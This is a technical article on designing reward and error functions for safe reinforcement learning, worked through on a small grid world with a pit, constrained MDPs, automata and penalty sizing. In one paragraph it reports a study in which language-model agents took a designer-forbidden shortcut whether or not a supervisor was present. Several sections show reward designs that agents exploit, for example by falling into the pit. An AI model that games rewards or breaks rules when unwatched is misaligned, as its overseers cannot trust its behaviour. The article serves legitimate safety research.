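# Reward and Error Functions for Penalising Unsafe States in Grid-World Reinforcement Learning

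## Grid worlds, rewards and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that yield the most reward in the long run. The designer specifies the reward rather than the correct action for each situation, so the agent's behaviour reflects any gaps in that reward.

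Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some situations are dangerous. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's goal as earning high cumulative reward while respecting safety constraints, both during learning and after the agent goes into use. The basic ideas are easiest to see in a grid world, a board of square cells on which the agent occupies one cell and moves up, down, left or right. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known suite of such boards, none larger than 10 by 10. On most of them the agent loses 1 point per time step, and several have a goal cell worth 50 points that ends the episode (one attempt, from start to finish).

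### The example grid

Speed and safety can conflict even on a smaller grid with smaller numbers. The example grid has 3 rows and 5 columns, with row 1 at the bottom.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | | pit | wall | wall | |
| Row 1 | start | slippery | | | goal |

The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right. The only unsafe state is the pit, a cell the designer forbids. When the agent moves right from row 1, column 2, it slips into the pit with probability 0.1. Every other move is deterministic. If the agent bumps into a wall or the edge, it stays where it is, and the attempt still counts as a move. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or the pit.

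Formally this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. Its states are the 13 cells that are not walls, and its actions are the four moves. The transition function gives the odds of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$P(s' \mid s, a), \quad \text{e.g. } P(\text{pit} \mid \text{row 1 column 2, right}) = 0.1$$

"Markov" means that these odds depend only on the current cell and the chosen move. How the agent got there makes no difference.

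The reward on the example grid has two parts, a step reward of −1 for each move and a goal reward of +10:

$$R(s, a, s') = -1 + 10 \cdot [\,s' = \text{goal}\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the move that enters the goal earns a reward of 9. The formula has no term for the pit, so an agent that falls in loses only the goal reward it would otherwise have collected.

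A policy is the agent's rule for acting, written as the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

The return is what the agent tries to make large, the sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, illustrates this with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. A step reward of −1 also encourages speed, and the example grid uses only that, with $\gamma = 1$. Leike and colleagues made the same choice for their boards, although they trained their agents with a discount of 0.99 to keep the value estimates from diverging.

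Two routes are worth considering. The short one runs along the bottom row in 4 moves and crosses the slippery cell. The long one goes up the left side, along the top row and down the right side, which takes 8 moves and carries no risk. Their expected returns, before anyone adds a penalty, are:

- Short route: 0.9 × (10 − 4) + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.4 − 0.2 = **5.2**
- Long route: 10 − 8 = **2**

An episode that ends in the pit has a return of −2, because the agent has made two moves by the time it lands there. An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route and falls in one episode out of ten.

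### Values and the Q-learning update

The value function extends this sort of calculation to every cell. It is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

The best achievable value, $V^*$, obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation, which says that a state is worth the best immediate reward plus the value of wherever the agent lands next:

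$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,[\,R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,]$$

On the example grid, one can solve it by working backwards from the goal. The cell next to the goal is worth −1 + 10 = 9, and the one before it −1 + 9 = 8. The slippery cell is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.2, where the pit has value 0 because the episode ends there. The start is then worth −1 + 6.2 = 5.2, which agrees with the route calculation.

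All this assumes that somebody knows the odds. An agent that learns by trial and error does not, and has to estimate values from the moves it makes. Q-learning, the most familiar method for small problems, keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent nudges the entry towards what it has just seen:

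$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the maximum counts as 0 if $s'$ ends the episode. (The quantity in brackets often goes by the name of temporal-difference error. It measures a wrong prediction and has nothing to do with safety violations.)

After moving up one cell from the start, the best an agent can do under this reward is to turn round and take the short route, for a total return of −2 + 5.2 = 3.2. The correct entry for moving up is therefore 3.2, although the long route as a whole returns only 2.

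The agent also learns little about the pit from the unpenalised reward. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$. When the agent first moves right from the slippery cell, the entry for that move becomes −0.5 whether the agent crosses safely or falls into the pit. The two outcomes produce different updates only after the value of the goal has spread back along the row. Once the agent has learned that the next cell is worth 8, a safe crossing pulls the entry towards 7 and a fall pulls it towards −1, so the average target is 6.2.

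As *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, Q-learning with a table of this kind provably converges to the correct entries if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The second condition is a problem for safety because three moves on the example grid lead straight into the pit, and the agent must make each of them repeatedly. Agents usually meet this condition by acting at random some of the time, and Leike and colleagues point out that random exploration offers no guarantee of safety.

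### Adding a constraint

A designer who wants the agent to avoid the pit regardless of its effect on reward needs a second signal. The error function $e(s,a,s')$ is positive when a step violates the safety property and zero otherwise. On the example grid, it equals 1 for a step into the pit. In constrained reinforcement learning, this is called a cost function.

A constrained Markov decision process puts the two signals side by side. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The agent is to maximise expected return while its expected error stays within a budget $d$:

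$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t e_t\Big] \le d$$

Many papers discount both sums, but the version here, like the one in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does not. Without a discount, the expected error of the short route is 0.1, which equals its failure probability, the chance that an episode enters an unsafe state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected error would be only 0.09 because the fall happens on the second move, so a policy that fails one time in ten would meet a budget of 0.09. The equality between expected error and failure probability also depends on the pit ending the episode. If the agent could climb out and fall in again, one episode with ten falls would add as much error as ten episodes with one fall each.

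The best route now depends on the budget. With $d = 0.1$ or more, the short route is admissible and the best return is 5.2. With $d = 0$, only the long route is admissible, and the return is 2. At $d = 0.05$, the best policy tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the two routes, which gives a failure probability of 0.05 and an expected return of 3.6. No deterministic policy within that budget returns more than 2. Kushwaha and colleagues connect the need for randomness with having several constraints, but this case shows that a single constraint is enough to create it.

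Some designers will dislike the coin because half of its episodes carry the full one-in-ten risk and only the average is acceptable. A stricter alternative is a rule that must hold at every step. For the finished policy, a budget of zero is equivalent, because errors are never negative and so can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But a budget on the final policy does not rule out violations during learning. Leike and colleagues built a grid world that does include this requirement, an island where water destroys the robot. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water as a side signal and is supposed to keep that distance above zero from the first episode on.

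### Why researchers use grids

The example grid has 11 cells from which the agent can still move, hence 44 entries in the Q-table and 4¹¹, about 4.2 million, policies that do not toss coins. A computer could check them one by one. It has no need to, because the backward recursion finds the best one almost at once. The failure probability follows from a recursion of the same form:

$$F_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, F_\pi(s'), \qquad F(\text{pit}) = 1, \; F(\text{goal}) = 0$$

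The constrained problem can also be solved exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to turn it into a linear program whose unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Return and expected error are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so the budget becomes one more linear inequality. Large problems have too many states for exact methods and can only be solved approximately.

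When a trained agent walks into a pit, the reward may have made that the best policy, or the learning may have failed to find the best policy. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but a designer who knows the exact optimum can tell which happened. This problem arises even on tiny grids. Leike and colleagues trained two agents based on neural networks for a million steps per run with 20 random seeds, and still discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce the variance of their results.

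Small boards also make it possible to change one thing at a time. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) reports an experiment on a 3-by-3 board with one forbidden cell. Learning got worse with the ban, even though having fewer cells to explore should have made it easier. The conjectured explanation is that the ban removed some of the paths by which the agent could reach the cells it needed.

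Grid worlds are much simpler than the places where robots work, such as warehouses. Leike and colleagues claim only that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in their grid worlds is unlikely to behave safely in more complex environments. Safe behaviour in a grid world does not show that an algorithm would also be safe in those environments.

### Which route is right?

In the example grid, the short route returns more than the long one (5.2 against 2) because the designer chose a step reward of −1, not because of the grid's layout. With a step reward of −0.1, the short route would return 8.62 and the long one 9.2, so even an agent with no notion of safety would take the long route.

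Leike and colleagues deal with this by giving each grid world a second scoring rule, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer wants. They concede that outside the laboratory this rule exists only implicitly, as the behaviour the designer has in mind. Writing it down also requires deciding how to weigh safety against reaching the goal. Under their rules, an agent that stays safe by doing nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

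A hazard can be easy to avoid when the visible reward matches the designer's wishes. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these boards into text and tested four language models on them. All four came close to the maximum score on the island. On another board, a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present, although the designer always objects to it. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The models were not trained on the boards or told the goal, so the result is better evidence of their default assumptions than of what a reward would have taught them.

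On the example grid, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the error function flags an unsafe state, and the size of the penalty then determines the agent's route. Alternatively, the designer can keep the two signals separate, set an error budget, and let learning adjust a multiplier until the agent stays within the budget. Either way, someone has to choose the penalty or the budget, and the right value depends on what the pit represents. A one-in-ten chance of falling may be acceptable to save four moves if a fall means a scuffed wheel, but not if it means an injured bystander.

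## Turning a safety property into an error signal

The rule "never enter the pit" describes a whole episode, but the error function has to return a number after every move. On the example grid, the error is 1 for a step into the pit and 0 for any other move. This translation is easy because the pit is a single cell, is always forbidden and ends the episode. If any of these conditions changes, the designer has to make choices that can affect which route looks safer.

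### States or transitions

An indicator is a function that equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. The designer can attach it to a state, as with the pit, or to a transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. Some rules require a transition. For example, the designer cannot penalise bumping into walls by attaching the error to a cell, because the agent ends the move in the same cell where it began.

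Many papers write the error as a function of state and action only. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this form, with values between 0 and 1. Such a function gives a slip and a safe crossing the same error, since both start with the same move from the same cell. The designer can instead assign the average error of 0.1 to every move right from the slippery cell. The expected error of the short route is still 0.1, but the signal no longer shows which episodes ended in the pit.

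The reward can also be used to define the error. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a rule by Hans and colleagues, who treat a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. This rule would fail on the example grid because a fall and an ordinary step both earn −1, so no threshold separates them.

### One charge or a charge per visit

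When the pit ends the episode, the agent can enter it only once. Suppose instead that the pit holds the agent for four steps and then releases it on the far side of the slippery cell. Suppose also that the long route now has a puddle, which the agent steps into with probability 0.2 and leaves on the next move. The two ways of charging then disagree about which route is safer:

| | Chance of a violation | Steps in violation, if it happens | Expected error, charged once | Expected error, charged per visit |
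|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.1 | 4 | **0.1** | 0.4 |
| Long route | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

A one-time penalty suits harm that happens once, such as a cracked lens, while a penalty for each visit to an unsafe state suits harm that builds up, such as heat or radiation.

Penalising only the first violation causes two problems if the episode continues. The agent needs to remember whether it has already been penalised, because otherwise the same move from the same cell sometimes incurs a penalty of 1 and sometimes 0. Further violations also go unpenalised. Ending the episode at the first violation removes both problems, but the agent then cannot learn how to behave after a violation.

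### Severity and the number of signals

A designer who thinks a puddle is less serious than a pit can give the puddle an error of 0.2 and the pit an error of 1. The total error then combines how often the agent enters these states with how bad they are. A budget of 0.1 would allow a fall into the pit in one episode out of ten, or a step into the puddle in every second episode. Two separate signals, each with its own budget, keep frequency and severity apart, but the designer then has to choose two budgets.

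Error values should not go below zero. If good behaviour earned a negative error, an agent could use it to offset a fall elsewhere in the episode. Wachi and colleagues note that their proofs rely on errors being non-negative.

### Risk as the probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, worked out the single charge in detail. They call unsafe states error states, collect them in a set $\Phi$ and end the episode when the agent enters one. The risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability of entering $\Phi$ at some point:

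$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(\exists\, i : x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

On the example grid, the risk is the failure probability $F_\pi$. Their error signal equals 1 only on an extra step from the error state to an artificial end state. The total error of an episode is therefore either 1 or 0, and its expected value is the risk. An agent can estimate the risk with a second table, updated in much the same way as its Q-table.

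They argue for a separate signal so that the return keeps its meaning. In a chemical plant, the return may be the yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the same number to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. They also distinguish risk from the variance of the return, which many earlier methods tried to limit. On the example grid, an agent that walks right and then up into the pit always gets −2, so its return has no variance even though its risk is 1.

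Geibel and Wysotzki maximise the value while keeping the risk below a limit $\omega$. To search for such a policy, they combine the two with a weight $\xi$:

$$V_\xi^\pi(x) = \xi V^\pi(x) - \rho^\pi(x)$$

At $\xi = 0$ the weighted score depends only on risk. The algorithm starts there and raises $\xi$ in steps until the risk of some starting state exceeds $\omega$. On the example grid the short route scores $5.2\xi - 0.1$ and the long one $2\xi$, so the short route scores higher once $\xi$ exceeds $1/32$. If both sums use the same discount factor, maximising the weighted score gives the same best policies as maximising the reward with an extra $-1/\xi$ on entry to an error state. At $\xi = 1/32$ this penalty is 32.

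With a limit of 0.05 and the usual start cell, the search stops before the switch and keeps the long route. The coin toss between the routes would give a higher return within the same limit, but Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly because they want the agent to be predictable.

The test grid is 6 by 6, and its left column and bottom row form 11 error states. One goal lies next to the error states and the other is in the opposite corner. Entering a goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. The risk limit is 0.13 for every cell outside $\Phi$.

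The lowest-risk policy kept all 25 of those cells within the limit and had a mean value of 0.442. The highest-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two cells. The search stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two that also kept every cell within the limit.

This was a mild test because entering an error state already forfeits the goal reward. Even an agent that ignored risk mostly avoided error states, and the two extremes differed by only 0.018 in value. The method also had no convergence guarantee here, because the value was discounted and the risk was not. Geibel and Wysotzki expected oscillations and attributed the stable result to the shrinking learning rate. They got the same policy when they also discounted the risk during learning, which prevents oscillations.

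*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* raises the more practical objection that the agent has to enter error states repeatedly before it can estimate risk accurately. On the example grid, an agent that has crossed the slippery cell 20 times has a 12% chance of never having fallen, in which case it would still estimate the risk as zero.

### When the past decides

Some rules forbid a cell only after something else has happened. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected such rules from crowdworkers for *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, for example "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." An indicator on cells cannot express this rule, because the same water cell is allowed before the agent walks on grass and forbidden afterwards.

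The usual remedy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state according to its input. The grass rule needs only two states, "no grass yet" and "grass touched". The automaton starts in the first, moves to the second when the agent steps on grass, and stays there. The error is 1 when the agent steps on water while the automaton is in "grass touched".

Suppose that row 2, column 1 of the example grid is grass and row 1, column 3 is water. An agent that steps up, comes back down and then goes right without slipping produces this sequence:

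| Move | New cell | Terrain | Automaton state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | row 1, column 1 | plain | no grass yet | 0 |
| up | row 2, column 1 | grass | grass touched | 0 |
| down | row 1, column 1 | plain | grass touched | 0 |
| right | row 1, column 2 | plain | grass touched | 0 |
| right | row 1, column 3 | water | grass touched | **1** |

An agent that goes straight along the bottom row enters the same water cell with an error of 0.

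The agent also needs to know the automaton's state. Without it, the entry for moving right onto the water would average over agents that had and had not touched grass. So the designer adds the automaton state to the grid state, and the 13 cells become 26 pairs. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, write the combined transition function as follows, where $L(s')$ is the label of the new cell and $\Delta$ is the automaton's rule for changing state:

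$$P^\otimes\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s'))$$

All other combinations have probability zero. The odds now depend only on the current pair and the chosen move, so ordinary Q-learning applies again.

In their version, the error is attached to a state of the automaton. The grass rule needs a third, forbidden state, which the automaton enters when the agent steps on water after grass. The error function returns 1 on entry. If the automaton never leaves the forbidden state, the designer again has to choose between penalising the agent once and penalising it at every later step. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) generalises this by giving each automaton state its own real-valued cost, so the penalty can vary with severity.

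The method covers what Goodall and Belardinelli call regular safety properties. A safety property is regular if every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps and a finite automaton can recognise the sequences of steps that make it certain. The table grows in proportion to the number of automaton states. One of their grid tasks uses an automaton with 22 states, which makes the table 22 times as large. A rule for the video game Seaquest, that the agent must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, takes 31 automaton states, mostly to count the steps.

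### Budgetary, relational and sequential rules

The grass rule belongs to a benchmark called HazardWorld, in which Yang and colleagues give agents a rule in plain English. Its grid version is a 13-by-13 board with lava, water and grass, and stepping on a hazard the rule names costs 1. The crowdworkers wrote 984 rules for it, of three kinds:

- A budgetary rule limits the number of visits, for example to lava at most five times. The error is a charge per visit, and the rule supplies the budget, which ranges from 0 to 5.
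- A relational rule sets a minimum distance from a hazard. The error is still an indicator on cells, but it covers the cells around the hazard too.
- A sequential rule makes a cell unsafe after some earlier event, as grass does for water. This is the kind that needs memory.

Yang and colleagues trained a network to turn the text into a map of the forbidden cells in view and a number for the budget. For sequential rules, they added a recurrent network that learns to summarise the past, instead of using a hand-built automaton. Without the map, the excess of violations over the budget was about two thirds higher, though the excess with the map was close to zero.

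Yang and colleagues constrain the average across episodes, although "at most five times" sounds like a limit on each episode. An agent that walks on lava ten times in half of its episodes and never in the rest would meet a budget of five. Enforcing the limit in every episode requires a counter, which is another automaton. Budget rules and sequential rules therefore overlap. For example, one of the crowdworkers' sequential rules allows a single walk on lava, after which lava becomes harmful.

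### A filter built from violation probabilities

An error signal can also decide in advance which moves the agent may try. Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, propose a method called ViGIS that first identifies the safe moves and then runs ordinary reinforcement learning among them. It scores each move with a violation measure:

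$$V_C(s,a) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i} \max\{0,\; \hat P(c_i \mid s,a) - p_i\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraints, $\hat P(c_i \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the move leads to a breach of constraint $c_i$, and $p_i$ is the tolerance for that constraint. Westley and Rens give the example of a taxi company that tolerates a 0.5 chance of driving into a storm but only a 0.1 chance of entering a high-crime area. A move counts as safe if its score is at most a threshold $\beta$.

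On the example grid, with a tolerance of zero, the three moves straight into the pit score 1, moving right from the slippery cell scores 0.1, and the other 40 moves score 0. A threshold of 0 allows only the long route to the goal, while a threshold of 0.1 also allows the short one.

Because the formula averages across constraints, a move that is certain to break exactly one of four scores only 0.25 when the tolerances are zero. Westley and Rens tried thresholds up to 0.8 on such a task, but a threshold of 0.5 allows a move that is certain to go off a cliff, and even 0.2 allows one with an 80% chance of doing so. Checking each constraint against its own limit would avoid this.

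The ViGIS-P variant calculates the scores from known transition probabilities and looks one step ahead. The ViGIS-L variant learns them by trial and error and adds a discounted estimate of later violations. It also subtracts tolerances from the 0-or-1 outcome rather than from the probability. At a tolerance of 0.1, crossing the slippery cell scores 0 under ViGIS-P, but its immediate score under ViGIS-L averages 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This difference did not arise in the two grid experiments because they used zero tolerances.

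In the larger of these, a taxi crosses a 10-by-10 grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms, and each move has a 0.2 probability of veering to one side. With $\beta = 0$, ViGIS-P averaged 0.71 violations per trial over 30 runs and ViGIS-L averaged 0.20. A cautious form of Q-learning that gives extra weight to bad outcomes averaged 1.51. Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than all three. In a second grid, where a robber must avoid a guard, neither variant committed any violations. On a pole-balancing task, ViGIS-L reduced violations from 7.92 to 5.65 per trial.

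ViGIS-L has lower figures, but it has to commit violations while it learns the scores. Westley and Rens suggest doing this learning in simulation.

ViGIS-P's remaining violations in the taxi grid all came from two cells. Even the safest move from those cells had a 10% chance of breaking a constraint, so the filter left the agent no moves to choose from. Standing still there eliminated the violations, but someone then has to come and move the taxi. A filter that checks one step ahead cannot keep the taxi out of such a cell, because entering it breaks no constraint.

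### Cells from which the pit is unavoidable

An extreme case is the unviable state, which is not itself forbidden but leaves the agent no way to avoid a forbidden one. Goodall and Belardinelli mention a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The example grid has no such cell, since even on the slippery one the agent can turn back.

Suppose, though, that a chute of two cells leads into the pit and that an agent that enters it cannot stop. If only the pit carries an error, the signal arrives two moves after the agent steps into the chute. If the error table starts at 0 and is updated with a learning rate of 0.5, the first fall changes only the entry for the last move, from the chute into the pit. The second fall also changes the entry for the move before it. The entry for stepping into the chute stays at 0 until the third fall, when it rises to 0.125.

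If the designer marks the first chute cell as unsafe and ends the episode there, the entry for stepping into the chute rises to 0.5 after one mistake. The failure probability stays the same, because every agent in the chute would have reached the pit anyway. But if the designer marks all three cells and lets the episode run, one fall adds 3 to the total error, which is then no longer a probability.

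The designer also has to know which cells are unviable, and that depends on the transition odds. If these are known, one can compute the lowest achievable failure probability of each cell:

$$F_{\min}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F_{\min}(s')$$

The calculation starts with a value of 1 at the pit and 0 elsewhere, and repeats until the values stop changing. Unviable cells end up at 1. Goodall and Belardinelli use a softer version and call a state safe if this probability is below a chosen $\varepsilon$.

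Marking cells that are close to the hazard is easier, but it can rule out good routes. If the designer marks the slippery cell, the expected error of the short route rises from 0.1 to 1, so the route no longer fits a budget of 0.1. Under a relational rule that forbids all cells next to the pit, the agent could not even make its first move without a violation, because both neighbours of the start cell touch the pit.

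Another way to get an earlier signal is to keep the forbidden set unchanged and add small penalties as a violation gets closer. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this on the task with the 22-state automaton by giving each automaton state a score and adding the change in score to the error at each step. One scoring rule, based on how close the automaton was to its forbidden state, made learning somewhat less stable and led to a worse final policy. Another, based on the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state, made learning more stable and led to the best policy. This is only one task, but it suggests that an early signal needs testing even when the final error is right.

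### Totals, probabilities and limits at every step

After choosing the error function, the designer must still define "within the limit". Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations. The table applies them to the short route and the coin toss between the two routes, on the original example grid with its terminal pit and no discount.

| What has to stay within the limit | Short route | Coin toss |
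|---|---|---|
| Expected total error | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected number of visits to unsafe states | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected error at each step | at most 0.1 | at most 0.05 |
| Total error, in every episode | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Error at each step, in every episode, fixed limit | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Error at each step, in every episode, changing limit | up to 1 | up to 1 |

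With a limit of 0.05, the long route passes all seven tests, while the coin toss passes only the first four. Limiting every step therefore excludes the gamble only if the limit holds with probability 1, rather than on average across episodes.

A limit on the expected error at each step can also be looser than a limit on the total. A route with two slippery cells, each with a 5% chance of a fall, would meet a per-step limit of 0.05 but still end in the pit in nearly one episode out of ten.

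The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is often what a designer cares about, but Wachi and colleagues describe it as hard to constrain directly. Expected visits are easier, and without a discount they can only overstate the probability:

$$P(\text{at least one visit}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits}]$$

So a policy that keeps expected visits below 0.1 also keeps the failure probability below 0.1. The converse does not hold when visits repeat. In the variant where the pit holds the agent for four steps, the short route has a failure probability of 0.1 but 0.4 expected visits, so it would violate the substitute constraint.

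Wachi and colleagues also show that limits at each step can express limits on the total. When a limit on the total has to hold in every episode, the agent tracks how much of the limit remains and never uses more than that in one step. The corresponding result for expected totals is less useful in practice because the limit at each step is the expected amount remaining under the policy, which the designer cannot specify before knowing the policy.

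Goodall and Belardinelli set a risk limit for each step by dividing the allowed failure probability $\varepsilon$ among the steps, and they replace any move whose risk exceeds its share. They say that equal shares are usually too cautious. On the example grid, dividing $\varepsilon = 0.1$ equally over eight steps gives each a limit of 0.0125, which blocks the slippery crossing even though its total risk of 0.1 does not exceed $\varepsilon$.

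The formulation also tends to determine when the agent is safe. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms for limits on totals usually reach the required safety only after learning has converged, while those for limits at each step in every episode typically also aim for it during learning. Being safe from the first episode requires prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can guarantee it when the transition probabilities are known in advance. When the method had to learn the risks without a model, it fell short on four of the five tasks that required a safety probability of 0.99, reaching about 0.98 on three of them and 0.894 on a small version of Pac-Man.

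## Adding a fixed penalty to the reward

The simplest way to use an error function is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a penalty $P$ and trains the agent on

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - P\, e(s,a,s')$$

The agent still maximises a single return, and Q-learning runs as before. On the example grid, a fall now earns −1 − P instead of −1. The short route ends in the pit one time in ten, so the penalty costs it 0.1P on average:

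- Short route: 5.2 − 0.1P
- Long route: 2

The two routes have the same expected return at P = 32, the penalty that Geibel and Wysotzki's weighting also implied. The agent takes the short route below that value and the long route above it. Raising P from 5 to 30 therefore lowers the expected return from 4.7 to 2.2 without changing how often the agent falls.

The Q-table gives the same value. At P = 32, a safe crossing still pulls the entry for that move towards 7, but a fall now pulls it towards −33, so the average target is 3. The start is one move earlier, so the short route is worth 2.

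### The switching penalty

The rule behind this works for any pair of policies. Let $G$ be the expected return before the penalty and $F$ the failure probability. If the error function fires at most once per episode, the penalised return is $G - PF$, and the agent is indifferent when

$$P^* = \frac{G_{\text{risky}} - G_{\text{safe}}}{F_{\text{risky}} - F_{\text{safe}}}$$

The switching penalty is the return gained by taking the risk, divided by the added failure probability. On the example grid it is (5.2 − 2) / 0.1 = 32.

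If the agent slips with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the short route returns 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−2) = 5.92, and the switching penalty rises to 3.92 / 0.01 = 392. The safer crossing needs a penalty about twelve times as large because the agent saves four moves on almost every trip and incurs the penalty on only one in a hundred. To rule out rare accidents altogether, the designer has to increase the penalty roughly in inverse proportion to their probability.

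The other rewards matter as well. If each move costs $c$, the goal pays $g$ and the slip has probability $p$, the two routes are equal at

$$P^* = c\left(\frac{4}{p} + 2\right) - g$$

The 4 is the number of extra moves on the long route, and the 2 is the number of moves that a fall saves. For the step reward of −0.1 considered earlier, at which the agent takes the long route even without a penalty, the result is −5.8. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the switching penalty by ten, so whether a penalty of 100 is large depends on the other rewards. On a bigger board, the designer would have to compare every risky policy with the best safe one, so general bounds on $P$ are useful.

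### The risk that a penalty permits

One can also solve the equation for the slip probability. On the example grid, the short route is worthwhile up to a slip probability of $4/(P+8)$, which is 1/27 at $P = 100$. A designer who chose 100 only because it seemed large has in effect accepted up to one fall in 27 trips to save four moves on each of the others.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared three imaginary trips: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

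They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average under each function before driving scored better than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so it describes the tasks as written rather than exactly what the agents optimised.

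Designers rarely calculate these numbers this way. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved well enough.

*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a more recent example of hand-set numbers. A robot car earns 500 for getting out of a dead end and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash, values chosen so that safety "clearly dominates". These values outweigh the small rewards for movement. But if we ignore those small rewards, a car that stands still earns 0, so attempting the escape has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below one half.

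### Removing the goal reward

On the example grid, a fall already lowers the agent's return before the designer adds a penalty. The agent loses the goal reward of 10 but avoids the 2 points it would have lost on its remaining two moves, for a net loss of 8. Each point of goal reward deters falls as much as a point of penalty, as the $-g$ in the formula shows.

Without the goal reward, a fall only saves moves. The short route then returns 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−2) = −3.8 before the penalty, the long route returns −8, and walking straight into the pit returns −2. The best behaviour depends on P as follows:

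| Penalty | Best behaviour | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Walk into the pit | −2 − P | 1 |
| 2 to 42 | Short route | −3.8 − 0.1P | 0.1 |
| Above 42 | Long route | −8 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the agent falls into the pit in every episode, because each move subtracts a point and falling is the quickest way to stop the losses. The upper threshold is 42 rather than 32 because the penalty now has to make up for the missing 10 points of goal reward.

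Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, shows the same effect by fixing the penalty and varying the step reward. Her 3-by-4 teaching grid has an exit worth +1 and an exit worth −1, and each move veers to either side with probability 0.1. The best policy changes several times as the step reward rises:

- Below about −1.63, the agent walks from the start to the −1 exit, because it is one move closer than the other.
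- Between about −0.43 and −0.085, it heads for the +1 exit, and from the far side of the board it cuts past the −1 exit to save time.
- At −0.04, it goes the long way round from most of those cells.
- Between about −0.022 and 0, it takes no risk at all, even if it has to bump into a wall until a sideways slip frees it.
- Above 0, it avoids both exits and keeps collecting.

If the designer removes the step reward as well, only the penalty is left, and an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score. *RLVP* (2026) reports this result in training, where success fell to zero on every random seed when there was a penalty but no reward for the outcome.

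### When ending the episode is a reward

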